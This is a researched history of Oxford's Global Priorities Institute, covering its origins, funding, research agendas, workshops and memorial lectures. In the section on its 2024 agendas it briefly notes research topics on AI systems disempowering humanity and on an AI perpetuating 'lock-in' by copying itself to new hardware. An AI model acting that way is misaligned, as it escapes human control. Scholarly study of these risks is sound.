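# The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford: Origins and Design of Its Workshops and Memorial Lectures

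## Where did the Global Priorities Institute come from?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and was open from January 2018 until the end of July 2025. It did research in philosophy and economics, and later also in psychology. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor. The staff studied how to do the most good with limited resources. In its closing history, GPI described this question as "relatively neglected within academia" when the institute was founded. The staff wanted academics elsewhere to take it up, so they ran workshops, named lectures and summer visits alongside their own research.

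The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and then act on what they find. Some give a tenth of their income to charities with strong results, and others choose their careers by asking where they would help most. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford, supports the movement. CEA was small when it began planning the institute. According to its *Fundraising for 2017*, it had 23 full-time-equivalent staff and spent about £1.3 million in 2016.

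Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as global health and extinction risk, to decide which deserve resources first. *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), a podcast interview with Hutchinson, who did most of the practical work of setting GPI up, includes an example of why this is difficult. Suppose one donor saves a child from malaria today and another helps avert a pandemic centuries from now. Hutchinson argued that counting the lives on each side is not enough, because the child's survival also has effects that last for centuries. The child may have children. But if the child had died, the parents might have had another, in which case the population would end up much the same. A proper comparison requires some view on such questions.

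Global priorities research was GPI's name for research into how to use limited resources if the aim is to do the most good. It includes cause prioritisation and more theoretical questions, such as how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Researchers can study what follows from the aim of doing the most good without deciding whether anyone is obliged to have it.

Longtermism is the view that the value of our actions today depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. If that is right, reducing the risk of early human extinction could matter more than almost anything else a donor might pay for. GPI's staff settled on longtermism as their main focus in the academic year 2018–19, after the institute had opened, as Greaves wrote in its annual report for that year.

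### From charity project to university institute

Until 2016 CEA was an umbrella for five largely autonomous teams, including Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. In July of that year William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and trustee of the charity, announced that four of the five would merge under a single management, with him as chief executive. His post, *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2016), also set out plans for an "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism". Greaves would be research director, and Hutchinson, who had been running Giving What We Can and had an Oxford doctorate in applied ethics, would be operations director. MacAskill hoped to open the institute in October 2017, if the grant applications succeeded.

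Work in the first months was mostly on those applications. By the end of 2016 Hutchinson and a colleague, Jon Courtney, had submitted four. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that one had been rejected, one would probably succeed and two had not yet been answered. It planned to hire two or three postdoctoral researchers, including at least one economist and one philosopher.

CEA housed the project during this short period and paid its first employees, Hutchinson and Courtney. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) credits Greaves and MacAskill as the founders and announces that the institute will move fully into the university. The institute had just won its first grant, a small one, and CEA judged that it could now operate on its own. CEA had also decided that it was running too many projects. In the same announcement, it closed its advisory service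 for wealthy donors and passed its policy work on existential risks to another Oxford institute. The move suited both sides, and it's hard to say whose reasons came first.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had opened in 2005 within the Faculty of Philosophy, took over the policy work. In December 2017 the university still did not recognise GPI as a separate body, so FHI officially employed Greaves and others working on the new institute. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that this slowed recruitment even when she had the money and a suitable candidate. At that point the research staff consisted of Greaves and MacAskill, with a third philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, due to join in January. A looser group of research associates, including a couple of economists, came to seminars and advised on the research agenda.

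Accounts of the opening give different dates. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, a wiki entry on the movement's main discussion site, gives January 2018, and Greaves wrote of "early 2018". The faculty's public notice, the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), is dated 6 April. GPI's staff list shows Greaves as director from 2017. The dates can be reconciled. Greaves led the project before it had formal status, the institute came into being in January, about three months behind MacAskill's target, and the university publicised it in the spring. The university's announcement also mentioned a launch lecture in memory of the economist Tony Atkinson.

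### The change of name

CEA still referred to an Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism in February 2017, but the name was no longer in use by December. When interviewer Robert Wiblin asked whether the change was meant to keep the university happy, Hutchinson replied that the university was content with it, but that the founders had their own reasons.

One worry was that people new to the phrase "effective altruism" often think it is about what individuals should do with their own money, whereas the institute also meant to study what governments and intergovernmental bodies should do. Relatedly, Hutchinson did not want the institute to spend its time on trivial questions, such as whether to buy fair trade coffee or coffee from poorer countries.

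The founders also wanted a name that would not put off good researchers by suggesting a position in an existing debate. This ruled out names using "welfare" or "well-being", because philosophers and economists already attach particular meanings to those words. Hutchinson thought "effective altruism" was "pretty fine" in this respect, with only some connotations among academics.

The last reason was permanence, the only one that bears directly on the tie to the movement. A young social movement may want to rename itself after a few years, but an Oxford institute that had taken its label couldn't follow suit and would be left with the old one. The institute therefore needed, in Hutchinson's words, "the name you're going to have for a hundred years".

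CEA had used the phrase "global priorities" before. The Global Priorities Project, which CEA ran with FHI, was one of the teams that merged in 2016, and MacAskill had said that CEA would probably stop using that label. Hutchinson did not mention the project among the reasons for the institute's name. Whatever the founders intended, the name had a practical advantage for an institute that hoped to attract outsiders, because an economist could accept an invitation from it without appearing to join a movement.

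### What it meant to sit in the Faculty of Philosophy

An institute at Oxford has to belong to a faculty, and GPI's founders were philosophers. This caused trouble with economists from the start. Hutchinson found that economists wanted to be in the economics department, because a post in the wrong department can count against them with academic hiring committees for years. The founders feared that GPI would come to look like "philosophy plus", a philosophy institute with a few extras.

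GPI's answer was to employ economists in one department and base them in another. *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, a GPI job advertisement, lists the Faculty of Philosophy as the employing department but gives the place of work as the Manor Road Building, where the economics department has its offices. GPI makes the offer "in partnership with" that department. The arrangement took time to work, and in the report for 2018–19 Greaves conceded that every researcher with a doctorate on the team was still a philosopher.

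Money was the other constraint. A charity can hire someone on an open-ended contract and expect to raise future salary later. Oxford requires the whole sum in advance, so to offer a five-year contract, GPI had to show where all five years of pay would come from. To offer a permanent post, it needed an endowment large enough for the interest to cover the salary indefinitely. Hutchinson put this at around £5 million, which is nearly four times what CEA spent on all its activities in 2016.

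Fixed-term posts were feasible but still expensive. The economics fellowship ran for four years at £41,526 to £49,553 a year, or about £166,000 to £198,000 in total salary. Hutchinson said that the university's indirect costs, where it charged them, came to at least half of a researcher's salary and often nearly all of it. On those figures, GPI might have needed £250,000 to £400,000 in hand for one mid-career researcher, before counting pay rises. Several layers of the university also had to approve the job and its salary before GPI could advertise it. Since Oxford already had permanent posts without full funding, administrators tended to ask why anyone was raising money for a new one.

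Most of GPI's posts were therefore temporary. Its *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) still offered a four-year contract.

### Who paid

Hutchinson had applied for academic grants, but only some small applications succeeded. She guessed that the large ones failed partly because she and her colleagues had prepared them quickly. Successful applicants could expect to wait about a year for the money, and rejected ones often got no explanation. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism were quicker, gave useful criticism, and wanted roughly the research that GPI wanted to do anyway.

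The largest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Global Priorities Institute* page records a grant of £2,410,953 over five years, awarded in February 2018 to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. Two private donors joined at the opening. The University of Oxford announced that Luke Ding, a financier who had first studied medicine, had committed over £1 million, and that Shamil Chandaria, an investor trained in economics and philosophy, had committed £1 million. The university said Ding's gift had secured several core posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen. Since a permanent post cost £5 million, the gift can only have paid for these posts for a number of years.

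Other sources give different totals. The EA Forum entry lists £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million from two private donors, while Greaves's report for 2018–19 lists £2.5 million and £3 million. Most of the difference in the Open Philanthropy figures comes from a supplement it added in August 2019. It revised its published figure to include the supplement, so £2,410,953 is more than it had promised at the opening. Rounding or exchange rates could explain the remaining gap of about £90,000 between that figure and Greaves's, since Open Philanthropy paid in annual instalments across two currencies. Ding and Chandaria account for a little over £2 million of the £3 million in private donations. The rest must have come from other donors or from further gifts by the same two, but Greaves did not break the sum down.

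By the end of 2019, private donors had given more than Open Philanthropy. Together they had given £5.5 million, which would have endowed roughly one permanent post.

Open Philanthropy's role grew afterwards. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, covers the later grants in its *Global Priorities Institute* entries.

| Award date | Amount | Paid through | Source |
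|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with August 2019 supplement | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) over five years | Americans for Oxford | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | University of Oxford | Good Ventures |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) over four years | University of Oxford | Good Ventures |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) over two years | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | Effective Ventures Foundation | Good Ventures |
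| October 2023 | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) in two grants | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford | Good Ventures |

The six entries total about $17.6 million. Their terms overlap, as one would expect if GPI needed separate funding before it could hire each new group of researchers.

### How separate was it from CEA?

GPI formally left CEA in 2017, but the two continued to work close to each other. They already shared an office when Hutchinson gave the interview. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, together worth $776,271, to the university and CEA for a new office at Trajan House in central Oxford. GPI and CEA would share it with FHI and the Forethought Foundation, another funder of global priorities research. Under the lease, the university took about half the building for GPI and FHI, and CEA took the other half, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan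 House* page.

GPI's tie to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was probably looser than the 2023 payments through Effective Ventures Foundation suggest. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* entry gives "Centre For Effective Altruism" as another name for the same registered charity. By 2023, however, the charity was acting as a fiscal sponsor, a legal home that holds money and provides administration for separate projects, and CEA was one of several such projects. The grants show that some of GPI's operating money passed through CEA's parent charity, but not that anyone at CEA decided how to spend it. Money held outside the university may also have been easier to use because of the rules on hiring, but that is a guess.

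GPI had people in common with CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy. MacAskill was still a trustee of CEA in September 2018, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, September 2018* (2018), while holding a research post at GPI. An archived copy of the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page from June 2022 lists him as chair of the advisory board, whose members included an adviser from 80,000 Hours and an analyst from Open Philanthropy, as well as eminent academics such as the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Michael Kremer. Hutchinson had explained in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's seat allowed GPI to ask its funder what research would be useful. On the Global Priorities Institute's last team page, the board consists entirely of academics.

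For most of GPI's life, people from its main funder and its parent movement were present when it discussed what to work on. Its researchers still seem to have reached their own conclusions. While Greaves was director, Mogensen argued in one of the first working papers that there were strong grounds for rejecting a crucial step in Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism. David Thorstad, a postdoctoral fellow, wrote several papers against the view that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, and GPI listed them with its other papers. Researchers were less free to choose their questions. Hutchinson wanted recruits who were "relatively value-aligned from the start", arguing that researchers who merely happened to work nearby would be hard to keep to a common agenda.

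## What did it set out to do, and why from inside a university?

GPI published the research agenda it wanted its researchers to share, and revised it several times. Each version is mostly research questions, but opens by explaining the institute's purpose. That explanation changed a good deal between the first and second versions.

### From winning acceptance to doing research

*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017) began with how little impression effective altruism had made on universities. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that most academics outside moral philosophy had never heard of it, and that many of those who had were hostile. They described the academic literature on it as small, often poor, and mostly criticism from outside. They wanted people to work instead on the problems that arise once someone takes the project seriously. They contrasted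 effective altruism with climate change, which has a large community of experts and where anyone who doesn't know the basics looks ignorant.

They gave GPI the mission of developing the ideas of effective altruism (EA) with academic rigour, gaining "widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia", and getting academics to work on questions that matter by the movement's standards. The mission statement doesn't list the tenets.

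By February 2019, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), which now had two co-authors from economics, no longer included the tenets. It gave the mission as conducting and promoting "world-class, foundational academic research on how most effectively to do good". It also added a vision of a world that sets its priorities by using evidence and reason to find out what will do the most good.

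Greaves and colleagues still hoped to persuade people, but they believed that a wide base of good research had to exist before many would adopt "an effectiveness-based approach to global prioritisation". Acceptance had been a goal alongside research in 2017, whereas in 2019 it was something that might follow if the research was good enough.

GPI did not explain the change of wording when it announced the new agenda. The change fits with the earlier change of name, which also put some distance between GPI and the movement. When a reader on the EA Forum asked where to post a reply to one of its papers, GPI encouraged academic publication, because part of its mission was to bring "EA-relevant research topics into the academic mainstream", where scholars can study them and still oppose the movement.

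The intended readers changed less. In 2017 they were academics who wanted to work at or with GPI. The 2019 version mentions economists and philosophers in particular, and adds anyone else who shares the mission.

The structure changed more. The 2017 agenda has three parts: which problems to work on, issues that arise whichever problem one picks, and how far effective altruism should guide a person's life or a government's decisions. In 2019 Greaves and colleagues cut these to two, longtermism and general issues. They moved animal welfare to an appendix of subjects that GPI wasn't working on "for reasons of capacity and focus". They also moved to the appendix questions about how far anyone should try to do the most good, under the heading "the scope of welfare maximisation".

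### Why longtermism came first

In 2017 longtermism was one of five topics under cause prioritisation, and Greaves and MacAskill introduced it as a very popular view among effective altruists. Fourteen months later it filled half of the main agenda, and its introduction no longer mentioned that popularity. Greaves and colleagues said they put it first because the ideas seemed plausible, would overturn a lot of current thinking if correct, and were being studied by few academics.

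The argument assumes that all the effects of an action count, including the indirect ones. Treating schoolchildren for worms, for example, may improve their health and schooling but also affect local politics, population size and economic growth. The argument also assumes that a given benefit counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Since humans and other sentient beings might be around for a very long time, longtermism could well follow. Economists and policy researchers usually suppose that nobody can do much about the far future directly and that the best way to help it is to promote growth, which is a large mistake if longtermists are right.

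Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, one of the 2019 authors and later GPI's assistant director, gave a further reason for the focus in *An introduction to global priorities research*, a 2020 talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global. He called it "partly a tactical decision", because researchers with a narrow subject can build on each other's ideas.

### How an outsider could find a project

The 2019 agenda lists relevant subfields under each project, labelled "PHIL" or "ECON". One project is about whether to prevent human extinction even if we don't know whether the future will be good. One argument for preventing it is that later generations may know more than we do, and they can only act on that knowledge if they exist. The philosophy tag is "moral uncertainty" (how to act when unsure which moral view is right), and the economics tags are "value of information" and "intergenerational governance".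 An economist who had written about when to wait for more information could find the project through these tags without ever having heard of longtermism.

Each group of projects also has two reading lists, one of academic works and one of informal pieces such as blog posts and talks. The lists show how little there was to read. On whether humanity's continued existence is a good thing, Greaves and colleagues listed seven academic works and ten informal pieces. Greaves or MacAskill had written or co-written five of the academic works, and four of those five were not yet published.

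In its October 2020 revision, the Global Priorities Institute (2020) kept the vision, the mission and the focus on longtermism, but now sorted the projects under philosophy, economics and interdisciplinary work. It warned that the projects were broad themes, and that anyone taking one up would first need to do significant work to find a question suitable for a single paper.

The revision also adds a section on forecasting the long-term future and expands the one on institutions. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explained the interest in institutions by citing research in economic history. Institutions can have very long-lasting effects, so redesigning them might be one of the more predictable ways to influence the far future.

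### Three agendas in 2024

In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced the joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. Four years earlier, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had said that the staff sometimes discussed whether they were creating a new field, as behavioural economists had done, or trying to influence existing ones. The separate agendas look more like an attempt to influence existing fields.

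The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) drops the heading "the longtermism paradigm", which GPI had found confusing because longtermism is also the name of a specific view. The long-term future still comes first, followed by a new section on which beings have minds that matter morally, and another on advanced AI.

The AI section starts with catastrophes. AI systems might disempower humanity, people might use them to build biological weapons, or the systems might weaken society in ways that make other disasters more likely. The section then covers what could happen without a catastrophe, including "lock-in", where some feature of society persists for an extremely long time because the AI system that maintains it can keep copying itself to new hardware. The last topic is whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

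In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill mentioned AI risk as a particular focus of the effective altruism movement. But GPI described it in 2024 as "a new focus area for us", and said that the work did not depend on longtermism. A separate GPI agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify the work.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) also covers AI. One question is whether AI could cause explosive growth, or whether the tasks that remain unautomated would limit growth. The agenda also treats AI as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the problem of getting someone with different interests to act on your behalf. Economists have studied how to design contracts and monitoring for human agents, and GPI hoped that some of this work would apply to AI.

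The psychology agenda was more controversial. One reader of the announcement objected that decisions about dangerous technologies depend mainly on institutions, politics and economics, and that psychology might deserve 5–20% of an effort to understand those decisions. A GPI psychologist agreed that psychology was only one angle but said that values and beliefs shape how people behave within institutions.

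### The case for a university

Michelle Hutchinson's main practical argument for working inside Oxford was recruitment. She told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who has left academia will find it very hard to get a top professorship later. GPI had already found very talented people who were willing to join only because an Oxford post kept that option open. She also wanted to move established academics from good research to more important research, and they would expect a proper academic post.

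Hutchinson also thought academic criticism would improve effective altruism's ideas. Effective altruists usually assume that all the consequences of an action count. Medical ethicists generally hold that a doctor choosing how to treat a patient must ignore whether the patient is a tax lawyer or a social worker, even though one may be of more use to others. Hutchinson wanted GPI to find out whether the medical ethicists have good reasons for this, because if they do, effective altruists may need to change how they weigh consequences.

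Her other argument was about influence. Journalists and policymakers consult academics, and academics teach the people who will later run the country.

Working inside a university had drawbacks. Academics do best by specialising narrowly, and top journals might not want papers on GPI's topics. Hutchinson therefore planned posts in which researchers spent half their time on the shared agenda and half on whatever would help their careers. She also worried about status. Philosophers tend to rank metaphysics above ethics and ethics above applied ethics, so she expected much of GPI's work to be deliberately theoretical.

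Academic work is also slow. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan said that an economics paper can take years, and he thought that people outside universities, who are often closer to the decision, should handle some questions. GPI would still write papers that prestigious journals were unlikely to take if the question was important enough. *Research Prioritisation at the Global Priorities Institute*, an undated note for fellowship applicants, distinguishes papers that reach decision-makers directly from papers that work by inspiring other academics, and prestige matters only for the second kind. GPI would not normally give high priority to an excellent addition to an existing literature unless it also helped with a crucial question.

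### Do the historical comparisons hold up?

Hutchinson also argued from history. Neoliberal economics had a bad reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but was dominant by the 1970s, which she put down partly to a concerted effort within universities. Her examples of failure were cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the attempt to build things molecule by molecule. Advocates of both got plenty of press attention before they had done much of the science, and they dismissed the cryobiologists and chemists in neighbouring fields, who tried to shut them out. She feared that effective altruists could annoy academics in the same way, by winning attention and money for quick answers to problems that others had studied for decades.

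The history of neoliberalism gives her some support. *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (Vaughan 2016) describes how neoliberalism went from the fringe to the dominant view in economics over about 40 years. Friedrich Hayek, the movement's main strategist, told supporters to stay out of politics and persuade intellectuals first. When Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, an outside foundation paid his salary, much as donors later paid for posts at GPI.

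The neoliberals worked through think tanks as well as universities. They eventually built about 400, and by 1987 the Institute of Economic Affairs in London had 250 major corporate supporters. Many businesses stood to gain from deregulation, whereas the future people whom longtermists want to help can't fund anything.

The neoliberals were also lucky. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian economists had thought impossible, and this made room for a rival theory. Vaughan also warned that nearly all successful movements rewrite their own history. And we can't learn from one success how many other movements invested in academics and failed.

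The failures are weaker evidence. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) thought it plausible that hostility from neighbouring scientists had stunted both fields, and partly blamed early publicity and disparaging remarks for that hostility. But Muehlhauser listed cryonics, nanotechnology and neoliberalism among the cases "investigated less thoroughly". The scientists may also have thought the claims were wrong, in which case politeness would not have helped much. Even if Hutchinson's explanation is right, a charity could do the research first and be polite about other people's work. Her case for a university seems to rest mostly on recruitment, where she had direct experience.

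### Was it advocacy?

An institute with a mission to win acceptance for a movement's tenets looks like a campaign. Researchers have to be free to find that a claim is false, and an institute that has promised to spread the claim has a reason to hope they won't. Hutchinson's description of GPI as the beginnings of "the academic wing of the effective altruism movement" adds to that impression. So does her remark that some donors wanted GPI to write up ideas so well that more people would accept them, when effective altruists already did. One such idea was giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare.

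In the 2017 agenda, Greaves and MacAskill called it particularly promising to study beliefs that effective altruists widely held but that nobody had defended rigorously. They wrote that either defending or criticising such a belief "would be appealing to us". They asked whether the movement's favourite causes were the right ones, and whether the future might contain more bad than good.

The papers are better evidence than an invitation, which takes little effort to make. David Thorstad wrote *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges a central argument for longtermism, while he was a fellow at GPI. People who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction often believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argued that the first belief undermines the second. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last about four more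 centuries on average, so surviving this one gains a few hundred years rather than millions. Reducing the risk has astronomical value only if the risk will soon fall very low and stay there, and Thorstad doubted that there was good reason to believe this.

Thorstad published this paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and a second, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, in *Ethics*, according to the Global Priorities Institute's closing list of publications. Thorstad also wrote against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Greaves still co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Thorstad and another GPI philosopher, Jacob Barrett. The book includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism.

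O'Keeffe-O'Donovan called it a "misperception" that GPI was the defender of longtermism, and in 2024 GPI's philosophers denied that they were "collectively advocating a particular view". Thorstad's papers support that denial, because they show that staff could reject the movement's conclusions and stay at GPI.

The objection is stronger against GPI's choice of questions. Hutchinson wanted academics to spend less time on whether we should try to do the most good and more on how. GPI put the question of whether we should in an appendix in 2019, and in 2024 it said that the limits of impartial morality played "some role" in its research but were not the main focus. A philosopher who thought the aim mistaken would have found little to do there. Many institutes take an aim for granted, as medical researchers do with the value of health, but many of GPI's intended readers would dispute its aim,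 because moral philosophers disagree about how much weight the impartial good should have.

GPI also did a little research openly aimed at gaining support. In its note for fellowship applicants, it gave priority to helping people who were already trying to do the most good, but allowed "a limited amount" of work whose only purpose was to increase the number of such people.

The topics in the Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) include how to spread "values conducive to effectively improving the world", which moral arguments lead people to give the long-term future due priority, and how to persuade policymakers to do more about existential risk. Other questions are more neutral, such as whether people who object to maximising welfare have misunderstood the idea or really disagree with it. But people who study how to spread a value have usually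 already decided that it is worth spreading. How to win acceptance for such values was therefore still one of GPI's research topics eight months before it closed.

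## How were the workshops and memorial lectures designed?

GPI drew in outside academics mainly through a series of two-day workshops. In GPI's 2018–19 annual report, Greaves wrote that staff and outsiders presented work in progress at the workshops, and that GPI interpreted "work in progress" very broadly. Presentations ranged from ordinary academic papers to ten-minute or even three-minute outlines of ideas the speakers had only just started on.

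The short slots suited a field with few finished papers. An economist who had never worked on human extinction was unlikely to have a full paper on it, but might have a question or an unfinished model. Greaves also valued the informal discussion, which helped people find like-minded collaborators.

The workshops still included longer talks. At the twelfth workshop, in June 2023, *Pluralist consequentialism and risk* (2023) had a 40-minute slot. It was about whether people who recognise several kinds of good, such as happiness, achievement and beauty, should be longtermists.

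### Who could come

Attendance was mainly by invitation. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, anyone could offer a talk by filling in a form, and GPI sometimes took applications from people who only wanted to attend. It looked for a "genuine interest" in the field, a good fit with the topic and a strong academic record. It also tried to balance disciplines and demographic groups.

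GPI preferred senior applicants, especially for the smaller workshops, because researchers in the field were "heavily skewed towards the junior end". It did not explain why this was a problem, but a field made up of doctoral students has few people who can supervise theses or sit on hiring committees. Students could still apply, and GPI had a separate summer programme for early-career researchers.

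The balance of disciplines helped with GPI's shortage of economists, since a workshop could bring them in without having to hire them.

At least some critics came, though asking for genuine interest might have kept them out. In December 2019 the economist Dean Spears presented "Arguments for short-termism", written with Mark Budolfson. They accepted longtermism's moral premises but argued that longtermists should mostly focus on the next few hundred years. One reason was that later generations will continue, ignore or reverse whatever we start. Healthier and better-educated children would make better decisions as adults, so investing in them might be the best thing we can do for the long term. Spears and Budolfson disputed what longtermism implies but did not challenge the aim of doing the most good.

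### How many workshops were there?

GPI numbered fifteen workshops. The first was on 18–19 March 2019, and two more followed that year. GPI cancelled the fourth, planned for 16–17 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread in Britain. It held the next four online, as three-day workshops, between December 2020 and December 2021. Workshops in Oxford resumed in March 2022. From 2023 there were two a year, a larger one in June and a smaller one in December. The fifteenth, on 9–10 December 2024, was the last on GPI's list.

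Fourteen numbered workshops therefore took place, but the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* counts 20 academic workshops. Some were outside the numbered series. Greaves's report mentions a special workshop on the economics of catastrophe. GPI had also planned one for March 2018 on causal inference and extrapolation, which is about whether a policy caused an effect and whether it would have the same effect elsewhere. It probably went ahead, since OxTalks, the university's events listing, includes a talk by the economist Sylvain Chassang at Nuffield College on Saturday 17 March 2018, about how to target subsidies for new technology. Greaves and Hutchinson organised the talk with the economist Eva Vivalt.

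That makes sixteen. GPI may have reached 20 by including the conferences that ended its summer programme, or by counting themed days separately. The Global Priorities Institute's *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019) describes the second day of the December 2019 meeting as a separate workshop, "Predicting and Influencing the Far Future".

The theme that day was a practical problem for longtermists. Forecasters usually learn how accurate they are by waiting for the outcome, which is impossible when the outcome is centuries away. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed prediction markets that pay out without waiting for the event, and argued that what we know about ordinary markets also applies to them. Steven Popper suggested doing without prediction and looking for short-term actions that would serve our long-term objectives across many plausible futures. The narrow theme let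 GPI invite forecasting experts, whether or not they had views on longtermism.

### How closely did the programme follow the agenda?

GPI organised the second workshop, held on 1–2 July 2019, with the Forethought Foundation, whose fellows were doctoral students in philosophy and economics. The Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019) lists two topics, longtermism and general issues in cause prioritisation, which are the two parts of the research agenda GPI had published that February. The programme had 30 talks and a 40-minute session of speed talks. GPI ran two sessions in parallel on the first afternoon to fit everyone in.

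Many of the talks were close to the agenda. Michael Wulfsohn wanted to help governments decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. The usual economic method fails here because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so Wulfsohn added a probability of extinction to the underlying model.

David Bernard spoke about how to estimate long-run effects without waiting for them. Suppose a government wants to know whether giving cash to families with young children raises the children's income as adults. A trial would take at least 20 years. Bernard proposed measuring the effect on test scores at age 11, then combining it with evidence on how test scores generally relate to adult income. The method needs strong assumptions and could mislead if, for example, the cash also affected later income in ways that test scores don't capture. By 2023 Bernard had written a GPI working paper on the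 subject with two of the institute's staff, which is the kind of result the workshops were meant to produce.

Other talks were on subjects that GPI had left out, so the agenda seems to have guided the programme without restricting it. The agenda had moved animal welfare to an appendix, but Heather Browning spoke about how to measure animal suffering and Zach Groff about whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had concluded from an evolutionary model in 1995 that they probably do. Groff reported an error in the model and said that the corrected version leaves the question open. Maximilian Negele argued for more work on the moral status of future minds, including machines, a topic that GPI made a main section of its philosophy agenda five years later.

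### The seminars

GPI also ran seminars, which were shorter and more frequent. OxTalks lists ten between February and June 2018, all on Fridays in the building where FHI had its offices. The speakers included Miriam Schoenfield, a philosopher at MIT, and Nava Ashraf of the London School of Economics, who spoke on "Altruistic capital". According to OxTalks, the series was still running in June 2020, when Andreas Mogensen and Christian Tarsney of GPI organised it.

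Some seminar speakers later gave memorial lectures. The Stanford economist Charles Jones spoke at a seminar in February 2018 and gave a lecture in 2021. Lara Buchak, a philosopher then at Berkeley, had already agreed to give the first Parfit lecture when she spoke at a seminar in February 2019. Her seminar title, according to OxTalks, was "Why we should guarantee a not-so-bad world for future generations", and she returned to that theme in the lecture three months later.

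### Why Parfit and Atkinson?

Derek Parfit and Tony Atkinson were leading Oxford academics who died about a year before GPI opened. Greaves described both as natural collaborators for the institute, and GPI named an annual lecture after each.

Parfit was a moral philosopher who did much of the early work on what we owe to future people. One of his best-known puzzles is the non-identity problem. A large policy, such as cutting carbon emissions, changes when people have children and therefore which children exist. After about a century, nobody alive would have existed if we had chosen a different policy. If we pollute, and people later have poor lives that are still worth living, it is hard to say whom we have harmed. Parfit was also sympathetic to effective altruism.

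The choice of Atkinson is less obvious, because he studied inequality. Marc Fleurbaey, an economist who gave the 2019 Atkinson lecture, said that Atkinson had not contributed much to the study of the long-term future, but that his tools were very useful there. In the Global Priorities Institute's transcript, Fleurbaey starts from Atkinson's way of giving priority to the poor. If someone's consumption rises by 1%, the priority of giving that person a little more falls by A%, where A measures aversion to inequality.

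The same idea applies to people living at different times, and gives a rate for discounting future money:

discount rate = pure time preference + A × growth rate of consumption

Pure time preference is any extra weight given to the present just because it comes first. Under the second term, a dollar matters less to future people if they will be richer than we are. If they will be poorer, growth is negative and a future dollar may matter more than a present one. Fleurbaey warned that the formula works only for small changes, not for catastrophes.

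Fleurbaey compared discount rates of 1.5%, 4.5% and 7% that economists or governments had used for climate policy. At those rates, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $226, $12 and $1 today, so the weight given to the far future depends heavily on the rate chosen.

### Who gave the lectures?

GPI set up the Atkinson series with Oxford's Department of Economics. It ran the Parfit series itself, with the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, joining in 2025. The dates below come from the organisers' pages.

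| Year | Atkinson lecture | Parfit lecture |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 February: Yew-Kwang Ng, "Global Extinction and Animal Welfare" | None |
| 2019 | 11 June: Marc Fleurbaey, "Valuing (far) future generations" | 23 May: Lara Buchak, "Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats?" |
| 2021 | 17 June: Charles Jones, "The Past and Future of Economic Growth" | 14 June: Orri Stefánsson, "Should welfare equality be a global priority?" |
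| 2022 | 13 June: Ingela Alger, "Evolutionary foundations of morality and altruism" | 16 June: Jeffrey Sanford Russell, "Problems for Intergenerational Equity" |
| 2023 | 9 June: Christian Gollier, "The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties" | 13 June: Katie Steele, "Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation" |
| 2024 | 16 May: Daron Acemoglu, "Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI" | 12 June: Theron Pummer, "Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem" |
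| 2025 | 18 June: Jeffrey Ely, "Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence" | 16 June: Jacob Nebel, "The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles" (working title) |

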